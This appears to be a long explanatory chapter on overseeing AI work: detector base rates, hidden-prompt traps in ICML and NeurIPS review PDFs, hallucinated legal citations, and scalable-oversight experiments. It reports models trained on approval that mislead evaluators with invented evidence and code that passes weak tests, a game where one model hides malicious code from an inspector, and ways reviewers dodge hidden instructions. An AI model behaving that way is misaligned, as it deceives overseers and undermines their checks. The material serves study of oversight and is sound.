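For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Peter Scarfe and colleagues tested whether experts notice AI writing in their own field. They submitted answers written by GPT-4 to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading, under the names of 33 fictitious students. The markers, who didn't know about the study, failed to flag 94 percent of the AI submissions and on average graded them half a classification band higher than those of real students.

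The markers knew enough psychology to judge whether an answer was right, but that didn't help them tell who had written it, and the AI's good answers gave them little reason to be suspicious. The experiment can't provide a false-positive rate, because some of the real students may also have used AI.

The result is now mainly of historical interest, because many readers have since seen far more AI prose. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer tested how much this experience helps. They asked people to judge whether a person or an AI had written each nonfiction article. People who rarely used AI did about as well as guessing. But when five frequent users judged 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong about only one, even though the researchers had paraphrased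 some of the AI articles or altered them to seem more human.

The frequent users were experts on AI prose and didn't need to be experts on the articles' subjects. An overseer who can't judge a market report might therefore find a colleague who can tell whether a chatbot wrote it. Five careful readings per document are too expensive for routine use but may be reasonable before a serious accusation. The five readers in the study were unusually good, so a manager who merely uses a chatbot every day may not be as accurate.

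### Why a flag can mean different things in different offices

Detection software is cheaper than five readers, but its precision, like that of the automated check in Claude Code, depends on how common violations are. Suppose an organization runs 10,000 documents through a detector that catches 90 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones.

| | If AI wrote 10% of the documents | If AI wrote 1% |
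|---|---|---|
| AI-written documents | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI-written documents flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Human documents wrongly flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 48% |

In the second case, a flagged employee is slightly less than 50 percent likely to have used AI. A manager who knows only that the false-positive rate is 1 percent may wrongly conclude that the likelihood is 99 percent.

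People who write a lot are also more likely to be falsely accused. If an honest employee submits 40 documents and the detector's mistakes are independent, there is a 33 percent chance that it will wrongly flag at least one. The mistakes may not be independent, because some people's ordinary writing resembles AI prose. Such a person could receive several false flags, and a manager might mistake the repetition for stronger evidence.

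The best current detectors have made this problem much smaller. At the error rates Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Carbon, about 99 percent of its flags would be correct if AI had written 1 percent of the documents, and about 90 percent if AI had written 0.1 percent. The measured false-positive rate is imprecise because it is based on a single mistake. If the true rate were five times higher, about 95 percent of flags would still be correct if AI had written 1 percent of the documents.

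Those calculations don't cover mixed authorship or text altered to avoid detection. They also depend on the office's human-written documents resembling the ones in the test. An employer can check this by running the detector on a few thousand of its own documents from before 2022, none of which should be flagged.

### Estimating AI use without accusing anyone

Documents that predate AI writing tools can also help an overseer estimate how common AI writing is without identifying who produced it. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) did this for complaints filed in US federal courts by people without lawyers. He looked for three features of AI writing in 12,842 complaints from 2018 to 2025, and used those from before ChatGPT to set the threshold for a flag. After subtracting the share flagged in the earlier period, he estimated that 13.9 percent of later complaints showed signs of AI drafting.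 This figure excludes complaints written on standard court forms, where AI use is harder to detect.

Subtraction corrects for false positives but not for AI texts that the detector misses. If *q* is the share of documents flagged now, *f* the share flagged in the old documents, and *d* the detection rate, the share written with AI is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose a detector flags 5 percent of a firm's old reports and 20 percent of its new ones, and catches 80 percent of AI-written reports. Subtracting the old rate from the new one gives an estimate that 15 percent of the new reports are AI-written. The formula gives 20 percent because it also accounts for the AI-written reports the detector misses. The estimate can still be too high if human writing has changed for reasons unrelated to AI. In the federal courts, people without lawyers filed 11 percent of civil cases before ChatGPT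 and 17 percent afterwards, so the new filers may write differently from the old ones.

Cohen-Sasson also found that complaints with signs of AI drafting cited far more legal authority than the others, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest. This doesn't prove that AI made the complaints worse, because people with weak cases may be more likely to use it. But an overseer who treated a large number of citations as a sign of quality would have favored the complaints that courts dismissed more often.

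A firm can use this kind of estimate to check whether its disclosure rule is working. If authors declare AI use in 3 percent of reports and the estimate is 20 percent, they aren't disclosing most of their AI use. The firm can then change the rule or make disclosure easier without proving anything about a particular employee.

### The hidden instructions at ICML 2026

Overseers can avoid the uncertainty of judging prose by preparing a document so that an AI that reads it will leave a mark. The organizers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading AI conference, did this with the papers they sent to reviewers.

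ICML had two rules on reviewers' use of AI language models. One banned it, and the other let reviewers use the models to understand papers and polish their reviews. The organizers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either rule. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers under the ban used AI anyway, in 795 reviews.

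The organizers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF for any AI model to include both phrases in its review. A person reading the PDF normally wouldn't see the instruction. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form, the review usually contained both phrases. The organizers searched each review for the phrases assigned to that paper, and a person read every match to rule out cases where the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it.

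A human reviewer could use both phrases by coincidence, but this is extremely unlikely. Suppose an honest review happens to contain five phrases from the list. The chance that both of the phrases chosen for that paper are among those five is roughly

(5 / 170,000)² ≈ 1 in a billion

The 795 reviews were about 1 percent of the total, so ICML received roughly 80,000. In this example, the chance of even one coincidence among all of them is below 0.0001. The organizers also give a figure of 0.0001, for the chance of wrongly flagging even one review among all those covered by the ban. An ordinary detector with a false-positive rate of 1 percent would wrongly flag about 400 honest reviews if the ban covered half of the 80,000.

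Someone who knows nothing about machine learning could run the check, because it only involves searching a review for two phrases. They wouldn't have to decide whether the review is good or sounds like AI. Agarwal and colleagues say they weren't judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions, only whether reviewers had broken a rule they had accepted.

### Why 795 is a minimum

The hidden instruction could work only if a reviewer gave the PDF to an AI model, the model followed the instruction, and the reviewer left both phrases in the text. In the organizers' tests, most models followed it more than 80 percent of the time. If 80 percent of the models' reviews had contained the phrases, the 795 detected reviews would imply about 990 that were pasted unchanged from a model's output. This estimate excludes reviewers who rewrote the output, removed the instruction, or described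 the paper to a chatbot in their own words.

Reviewers could also have avoided the trap deliberately, since it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues say it may have caught only some of the most careless violations. The "1 percent of all reviews" figure also understates the violation rate among reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use it.

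ICML deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of theirs. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of submissions, because the reviewer their authors had designated to review in return had broken the rule. These rejections give co-authors a reason to watch one another, but they also punish those who followed the rules for a violation they may have had no way of knowing about.

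### Objections to the trap

NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, banned reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because the papers are confidential. In 2026, it used hidden instructions to enforce the ban. Reviewers soon noticed the instructions, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found them after converting PDFs to Word documents. He objected that "designing a trap that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship" that reviewing depends on.

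Auer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction themselves, as some researchers have done to get favorable reviews from AI. He withdrew the objection after finding a similar instruction in a second paper. When reviewers asked, the NeurIPS committee told them not to penalize authors, but a reviewer who didn't ask might have rejected a paper over an instruction its authors hadn't planted.

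Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews that colleagues had copied from chatbots. Support and offense are both credible reactions, because a trap is a small insult to every honest reviewer but spares authors some careless reviews. ICML had a stronger case for setting a trap than most employers would, since its reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use AI and could have said they preferred a rule that allowed some AI use.

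ICML's test would be much less reliable if the phrases weren't chosen at random. Reviewers reported that the NeurIPS instructions asked for phrases such as "The claims of the paper", which a person might easily write. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. NeurIPS has not explained how it decides whom to accuse, so its false-positive rate is unknown. ICML's 0.0001 figure can't be applied to NeurIPS, because it depends on choosing rare pairs of phrases at random for each paper.

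Employers could use the method to detect some leaks. If an employee pastes a confidential file containing a hidden instruction into a chatbot, a telltale phrase may appear in the finished report. A firm could put a different pair of phrases in each client's files and search outgoing documents for them, without knowing anything about the client's business. The search would miss an employee who used the chatbot only to understand the file.

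The method also becomes weaker as people and models adapt. A reviewer who has heard of the trap can first ask a chatbot to look for hidden instructions. AI companies train their models to ignore instructions hidden in documents, because attackers use them to make AI systems misbehave. A model that resists these attacks better will leave fewer marks for an overseer to find. The organizers can change how they hide the instruction each year, but they will need to test every new version on current models.

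### Counting false citations in court

False citations are easier to count than hidden AI use. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of court cases involving them. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the list contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers, according to Hicks.

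Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, though he also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A false citation therefore reaches the list only if somebody notices it, a judge chooses to write about it, and Charlotin or one of his contacts finds the decision. The list leaves out false citations that judges ignore and those in cases that settle before a judge writes about them. It covers the United States especially well because American court records are easier to obtain.

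New cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and doesn't consider false citations a major problem. He told Robert there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

Some of the apparent decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that his list contained 712 decisions in December 2025. The four quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, he must have added about 230 older decisions after December. In May 2026, he told Scientific American, for *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, that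 the number had plateaued at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, but his current figures for the first two quarters are higher. The third-quarter figure may also rise.

Whether 2,334 is a large number depends on how many false citations went unnoticed. Researchers can look for those by checking every citation in a collection. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references were invented in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint moderators had caught only a fraction of them. No comparable audit of court filings exists, partly because many filings and some decisions are available only for a fee.

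### Better models, more citations

Better models may reduce the error rate more than they reduce the work of checking. In *Who Checks the Citations*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted one as false if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference number. The share of false citations fell from about 25 percent with early models to 1.23 percent with a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

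That result doesn't contradict Charlotin's explanation, because the decline he reports came in 2026, after the newest of those eight models. But Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones that are harder to verify. If a new model makes half as many errors per citation but cites three times as many cases, a brief will contain 50 percent more false citations.

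Lawyers can't avoid the problem by paying for specialist software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI legal research tools gave false information 17 to 33 percent of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering. The tools have probably improved since, but lawyers still have to check what they produce.

### Which errors a non-expert can check

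Liu and colleagues also tested how well AI models find citation errors. These ranged from invented cases, which a clerk can catch by looking them up, to real cases that don't support the argument. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written summaries of court decisions, only 42 of which were correct. The models could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions.

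| Error | What it takes to find it | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looking up the reference | 100% |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | Looking up the reference | 100% |
| The words of a quotation are wrong | Searching the text of the decision | 95.2% |
| The case does not support the claim | Reading the decision carefully | 83.2% |
| The page number is wrong | A copy with the official page numbers | 52.8% |
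| A later court overturned the decision | A database that tracks later rulings | Not tested |
| The argument harms the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Not tested |

The low score for page numbers is mostly due to limited access to records, not legal difficulty. Many free copies of decisions don't show the official page numbers, which may be available only in subscription databases. Anyone can compare two numbers, so an overseer might gain more from buying access to records than from hiring an expert.

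The perfect scores in the first two rows are probably too high. Liu and colleagues made sure their invented cases didn't exist by citing nonexistent law reports. A chatbot is more likely to cite a real series of reports, which looks more plausible. Some of those citations will lead to a different real case, which the second row covers, but others will match no case.

Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the planted errors, but only 40.8 percent of its flags were right. The researchers combine the two figures in an F1 score, which is high only when both are:

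F1 = 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 / (0.408 + 0.844) = 0.55

A newer system, Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 4.8 model, raised the F1 score to 68.8 percent by raising fewer flags. It found 62.8 percent of the errors, and 76.1 percent of its flags were correct. It did worse than GPT-5 at finding cases that didn't support the claim, catching 66.4 percent of them. The two systems used different search software, so the comparison isn't purely between models. Both models are older than the best ones now available, which would probably do better.

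A smaller share of flags would be correct in ordinary briefs because errors are rarer there, just as AI detectors do worse when AI text is rare. About a quarter of the 4,499 citations in the benchmark contained an error. The published figures imply that Claude Code wrongly flagged roughly 6 percent of the genuine citations, if each false flag fell on a different citation. If only one citation in a hundred were wrong, about one flag in eleven would be right. That is acceptable if a flag leads a clerk to spend two minutes looking up a case, but a judge who imposed a penalty based on a flag alone would usually punish an innocent lawyer.

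Failing to find a case is also weaker evidence of fabrication than it seems. CourtListener lacked about 10 percent of the citations in the original briefs, although almost all of them were genuine. In the test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9 percent of these missing citations, while GPT-5 flagged 25 percent because it more often looked elsewhere before deciding. A clerk who treated every missing case as invented would make the same mistake. In Canada, a free national database has nearly complete coverage of recent decisions, so a failed search there is much stronger evidence.

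Some of the false alarms were real mistakes by human lawyers. The models found more than ten errors, such as a misspelled party name or a transposed digit, in the original briefs, which lawyers had filed in the courts of appeals years before ChatGPT existed. A wrong name or number therefore doesn't prove that a lawyer used AI.

The test used short excerpts, typically with two citations each, and GPT-5 still ran out of its 30 allotted steps on 29.5 percent of them. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than a thousand citations. Software can check such a brief in pieces, but each citation adds work, and reading decisions takes much more work than looking up references.

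A brief can also harm a client even when every citation is accurate. Hicks describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A lawyer who knows the case might notice a missing argument by comparing the new brief with the earlier filings. A client could make the same comparison but would probably not know which omitted arguments were worth keeping.

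## Experiments with weak judges of stronger AI systems

A client who can't tell a good legal brief from a bad one will sometimes approve a bad one, but measuring how often this happens requires knowing which briefs were bad. Researchers in scalable oversight therefore choose questions that the experimenters can answer but the judge can't. The judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides whether to accept a stronger model's answer, and the experimenters check that decision against an answer key.

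*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of this design, known as sandwiching because the AI model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who know the answers. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from specialist exams, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult. On their own, they got 57 percent of the exam questions and 49 percent of the story questions right. With help from a chatbot that was often wrong, they got 75 and 77 percent, about ten points better than the chatbot alone.

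Participants did this partly by asking the chatbot for quotations they could find in the story, or by asking about each possible answer in a fresh conversation to see whether it contradicted itself. Neither tactic requires knowledge of the subject. But the chatbot also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. When participants' combined vote on an exam question had the highest possible confidence rating, it was wrong 19 percent of the time.

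The results come from only eight people. The researchers excluded two others who did so well without help that they hardly counted as non-experts. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked, whereas a manager who approves a market report may never find out whether it was right.

### Debate

In a debate experiment, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. The mathematical case for debate assumes debaters who play perfectly, and the experiments test whether debate helps the judge when the debaters are real models.

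Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used two-answer questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. Each debater made three arguments of up to 150 words and could quote from the story, and software marked quotations that matched the text as verified. For comparison, some judges instead heard from a single AI adviser, which defended the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

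| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. The researchers had models write several versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive, which helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. When they did the same for the single adviser, judges became less accurate, because the adviser improved most when defending a wrong answer.

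People who judged debates also had a good sense of when they might be wrong. Without the verdicts in which they were less than 75 percent confident, 65 percent of the questions would have remained, and the judges would have been right on 94 percent of those. An overseer could use judges' confidence to decide which cases to send to an expert.

The judges in this experiment lacked only the story, and the verified quotations gave them accurate excerpts from it. Khan and colleagues point out that without verification, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different plot and the judge could not tell.

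In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate also helps when the judge lacks skill rather than information. They used only AI models as judges, with nine sets of questions on subjects including mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine sets, but a judge who answers the question alone is a harder baseline for debate to beat.

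When only the debaters could read a source text, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than alone. All the judges did better still when they read the text themselves, so an overseer who can obtain a source should read it before arranging a debate about it. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 did better as a judge with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse than when it answered alone. Extra rounds of argument made no significant difference.

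Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI. Judges were about equally likely to believe a lone adviser whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the adviser, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones.

To illustrate this trade-off with made-up numbers, suppose an adviser answers 88 of 100 questions correctly. A judge who accepts every answer is right 88 times but catches none of the 12 errors. If a debate leads the judge to accept 85 percent of the right answers and reject 60 percent of the wrong ones, the judge catches about 7 errors, rejects about 13 good answers, and is right only 82 times. The debate makes the judge less accurate overall but much better at detecting errors, which is worthwhile if missing an error is far worse than having to recheck a good answer.

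In both experiments the researchers told the models to debate but didn't train them to win, although Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. The models had also already learned to be somewhat honest, which may have made them poor advocates for wrong answers.

### Critique

Like a debate opponent, an AI critic points out possible faults in a piece of work and leaves a person to decide which are real. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI with planted violations. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The programmers also had to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers then used people's ratings of AI-written critiques to train a critic called CriticGPT.

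CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than experienced human contractors, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Even ordinary ChatGPT caught more than they did. The contractors wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library the code used.

The AI critics also reported far more problems that were trivial or didn't exist. The more claims a critic made, the more bugs it caught and the more false alarms it raised. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, deleting some and adding others, wrote reviews about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer false alarms. In their citation tests, Liu and colleagues found that newer models still have a tradeoff between missed errors and false alarms.

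McAleese and colleagues then ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human reviewer had rated "flawless". When it claimed to find a problem, a second person reviewed the answer along with the critique, and agreed 24 percent of the time that the problem was serious. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24 percent covers only answers it had flagged. Flagging is still useful, because an overseer with time to recheck 100 approved documents would probably find more faults by choosing ones a critic had flagged than by choosing at random.

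In one experiment with the hardest programming problems, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, without running the code. AI critiques did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect this was because they had generated a great many solutions to find each pair, while the critic got only one attempt at finding the bug. A critic that uses more computing power might do better.

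Training on planted bugs also taught one version of CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. A firm that scores its reviewers on planted false citations could similarly teach them to neglect real citations that don't support the text.

### Training a strong model on a weaker one's judgments

Debate and critique help a weak judge evaluate particular answers. Another approach trains a stronger model on the judge's imperfect evaluations, in the hope that it will learn what the judge was trying to do without copying the judge's mistakes.

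Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with a small AI model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it sometimes got wrong. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. To find out how well the larger model could have done, they also trained a copy of it on correct answers. Their measure of success is

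performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the copy 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when it learned from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. A training change that reinforced the student's confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, helped most when the gap was large. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised recovery from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The large model presumably already had much of the ability it needed, and the labels mainly indicated which task to do.

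The method worked much worse on the task most like oversight, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. They also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, and where the gap was large, too much training made them less accurate. Stopping training at the right moment would have helped, but the researchers could find that moment only by checking the correct answers, which a real overseer would not have.

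Burns and colleagues warn that their experiment may be easier than the real problem in some ways. Their large models were trained on much human writing about the kinds of tasks tested, whereas future models may have abilities that no human text demonstrates. Future models may also be better at predicting what a human supervisor would say, and so more likely to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

Later theory and experiments in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) point to similar limits. The supervisor must be reasonably accurate, its confidence must match how often it is right, and the student should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

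Suppose a firm's clerks correctly judge whether a source supports a claim 70 percent of the time. A model trained on their decisions may become more accurate than they are. But when the model and a clerk disagree, the firm can't tell which is right without asking an expert. It would need an expert to judge at least a few hundred cases to find out whether to trust the model, though that is far fewer than having an expert check every case.

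### Combining specialists who can only rule answers out

Some work is too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be certain that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to use such judgments to estimate an AI system's accuracy without a complete answer key.

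Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, each covered by a different specialist. The overseer picks one specialist at random for each question and asks whether the correct answer is in their field. If it is, the overseer learns the correct answer; otherwise, the overseer can rule out that specialist's answer and check whether the AI chose it.

An AI that gave the right answer can't have chosen the one the specialist ruled out. An AI that gave a wrong answer had a 1 in *K* − 1 chance of choosing it, because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong answers. Among the questions where the specialist said no, let *h* be the share on which the AI chose the ruled-out answer. The estimated accuracy is then

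accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *h*

With four possible answers, an AI that chose the ruled-out answer 10 percent of the time would have an estimated accuracy of 70 percent.

Ruling out one answer is less informative than knowing the right one, so the overseer needs more cases to estimate the AI's accuracy equally precisely. If the AI is 70 percent accurate and there are four possible answers, the overseer needs nearly four times as many. If the AI is 20 percent accurate and there are 16 possible answers, the overseer needs 71 times as many. Yin and colleagues had this problem when they tested an AI on sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. On the smaller version of the test, the ruled-out answers alone gave an estimated accuracy of 11 percent, compared with 19 percent from a sample of correct answers. On medical abstracts, with many more cases, the two estimates were 69 and 70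 percent. Combining both kinds of information generally gave steadier estimates than using either alone.

Instead of using actual specialists, the researchers generated error-free replies from known answers. Mistakes by real specialists could greatly distort the accuracy estimate. Suppose 2 percent of the "no" replies are wrong and the AI's true accuracy is 70 percent. If the specialists' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the formula gives an estimate of about 66 percent with four possible answers but only about 50 percent with 16.

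An overseer checking a single answer would do better to ask the specialist responsible for the answer the AI chose. If the AI says the problem is the heart, the cardiologist can accept or reject that directly. Random assignment is more useful for comparing AI systems, because the same replies can test any number of them. Neither approach works well for a forty-page report, which has no short list of possible answers with a specialist for each.

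### When a model learns what evaluators approve

Developers commonly train chatbots on human approval. They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. This rewards answers that look right to the raters, who may not be able to tell whether the answers are right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small AI models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged the models' work from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. The judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

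The training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' answers were barely more likely to be correct. In one version of the reading test, the share of wrong answers that evaluators rejected fell from 59 to 35 percent after the training, and in another it fell from 53 to 30 percent. (Wen and colleagues report these results as a rise in "false positives", meaning wrong answers that people accepted.) On the programming task, the share of wrong programs that evaluators rejected fell by 18 points.

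After the training, the reading model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed simple tests but failed harder ones, as expected, since its training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The researchers chose this reward because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The evaluators approved more of the faulty programs after the training.

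Nobody told the models to mislead anyone, which made the problem harder to detect from their internal activity. A technique that had almost perfectly identified deliberately planted misbehavior this way did no better than chance here.

The models were far weaker than current ones, and evaluators with more time would probably have caught more errors. Where developers can check correctness automatically, for instance by running a complete set of tests, they can reward correctness instead of approval. But many professional judgments can't be checked this way. Mitchell and colleagues had suggested that AI agents might learn from tired users to write convincing summaries, and this experiment makes that more plausible.

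The same thing can happen in an office where no AI is being trained. If a manager approves every report whose links open, analysts will learn to supply links that open. The false citation about respiratory therapists in Deloitte's Canadian report had a working link to an unrelated page. A manager can make this harder by sometimes checking whether a source supports the claim, without announcing which claims they will check.

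### How oversight changes as the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's success depends on the difference in ability. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win a game. If the overseer has rating *O* and the system it oversees has rating *S*, then

P(overseer succeeds) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *O*)/400))

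An overseer with the same rating as the system it oversees has a 50 percent chance of success. If the system is 400 points stronger at the game, the chance falls to 9 percent.

The researchers had AI models play several oversight games and rated each model separately as the overseer and as the system being overseen. They compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers. The comparison showed how much performance in each role improved with general ability.

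In debates on one set of questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at getting judges to choose the wrong answer. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and on a fourth, ability made little difference for judges or debaters. In a game where one model hid a malicious function in a program and another inspected the program to find it, greater ability helped the hider more than the inspector, mainly because more capable hiders more often produced altered programs that still worked. Among working programs, those from more capable hiders were no more likely to fool the inspector.

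Engels and colleagues then calculated how often oversight would succeed in a chain, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each succeed 80 percent of the time give a 51 percent chance overall. For a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first model and the last, and with the best number of steps, they estimated a 51.7 percent chance of success for debate, 10 percent for finding malicious code, and 13.5 and 9.4 percent for their other two games. All the rates fell further for stronger systems.

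A judge guessing at random between two answers would be right half the time, so the debate figure is less encouraging than it looks. The rates are also projections from fitted ratings, not results from running the chains. They may not hold for current models, since the games used models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4o. Still, the wide differences between games suggest that the choice of oversight method can matter as much as the overseer's ability.

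### What a manager or a judge can use

A court resembles a debate experiment, because two informed opponents argue before a judge who may know less than either. Verified quotations seem to have been essential to Khan and colleagues' results. The legal equivalent is a citation to the exact passage, which a clerk can look up. A manager could ask an AI model to argue that a market report's main conclusion is wrong, with a page number and a source for each objection. The manager could then check the most serious objections. A model that only defended the report would be much less useful, and if it were persuasive, it could make the manager worse at spotting errors.

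The percentages in these studies don't apply to office work. In many experiments, each question had two possible answers and the judge knew that exactly one was right, whereas a market report can be mostly right or answer the wrong question. Serious errors are probably also rarer in office documents than in these tests, which would lower a critic's precision.

The judges were also unusually attentive. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who performed best on measures such as the quality of their explanations. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators for being right. The testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment, by contrast, became less careful as requests accumulated. A debate that takes ten minutes to read may help a judge with one important decision but would be of little use to someone who has to make 200 decisions that day.

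Most of the tasks were short. Many of CriticGPT's test programs were brief, while real bugs can involve several files. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that existing oversight methods mostly address single exchanges and usually offer experimental evidence rather than formal guarantees. An AI agent that works for hours can make a small mistake early on and base the rest of its work on it.

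These experiments also tested whether answers were correct, not whether anyone had broken a rule, so they provide no evidence about detecting leaks or hidden AI use.

### Will these methods keep working as AI improves?

The best reason for optimism is that the AI systems helping an overseer can improve along with the systems being overseen. McAleese and colleagues point out that AI critics will keep getting better while human intelligence will not. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, and Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. If this trend continues, an overseer with fixed abilities could supervise increasingly capable systems, because each system would face an equally capable opponent.

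Debate helped most when the judge lacked a document that the debaters could quote. Superhuman systems will differ from their overseers in skill as well as information, and debate barely helped where Kenton and colleagues tested a difference in skill. CriticGPT also failed to help people with the hardest programming problems. A debater may see the flaw in a brilliant argument and still be unable to explain it to the judge.

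How well a weak judge can settle a difficult dispute depends largely on how far it can be reduced to questions the judge can answer. A manager can check whether a company's sales fell in 2025 by looking up a figure in its accounts. But whether the company should enter a new market may depend on dozens of estimates that reasonable experts would weigh differently, and an honest opponent may have no single piece of evidence to show the manager.

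A more direct test would be to train models to win debates on tasks where the judge lacks skill, and check whether the judge's accuracy keeps rising. Kenton and colleagues proposed this kind of training as the next step. The test would still need questions with known answers, which become harder to find as AI systems surpass the experts who write the answer keys.

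## Audits of AI models and of the people who build them

When nobody knows what faults a system has, an experimenter can plant one and test whether auditors find it. Researchers have done this with AI models by training a model to pursue a hidden aim and then asking people who don't know the aim to find it. Developers face the same problem in practice because they don't fully understand the models they build. They choose the training, but they can't simply read a model's aims from the billions of numbers that training produces.

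### Finding a flaw planted in a model

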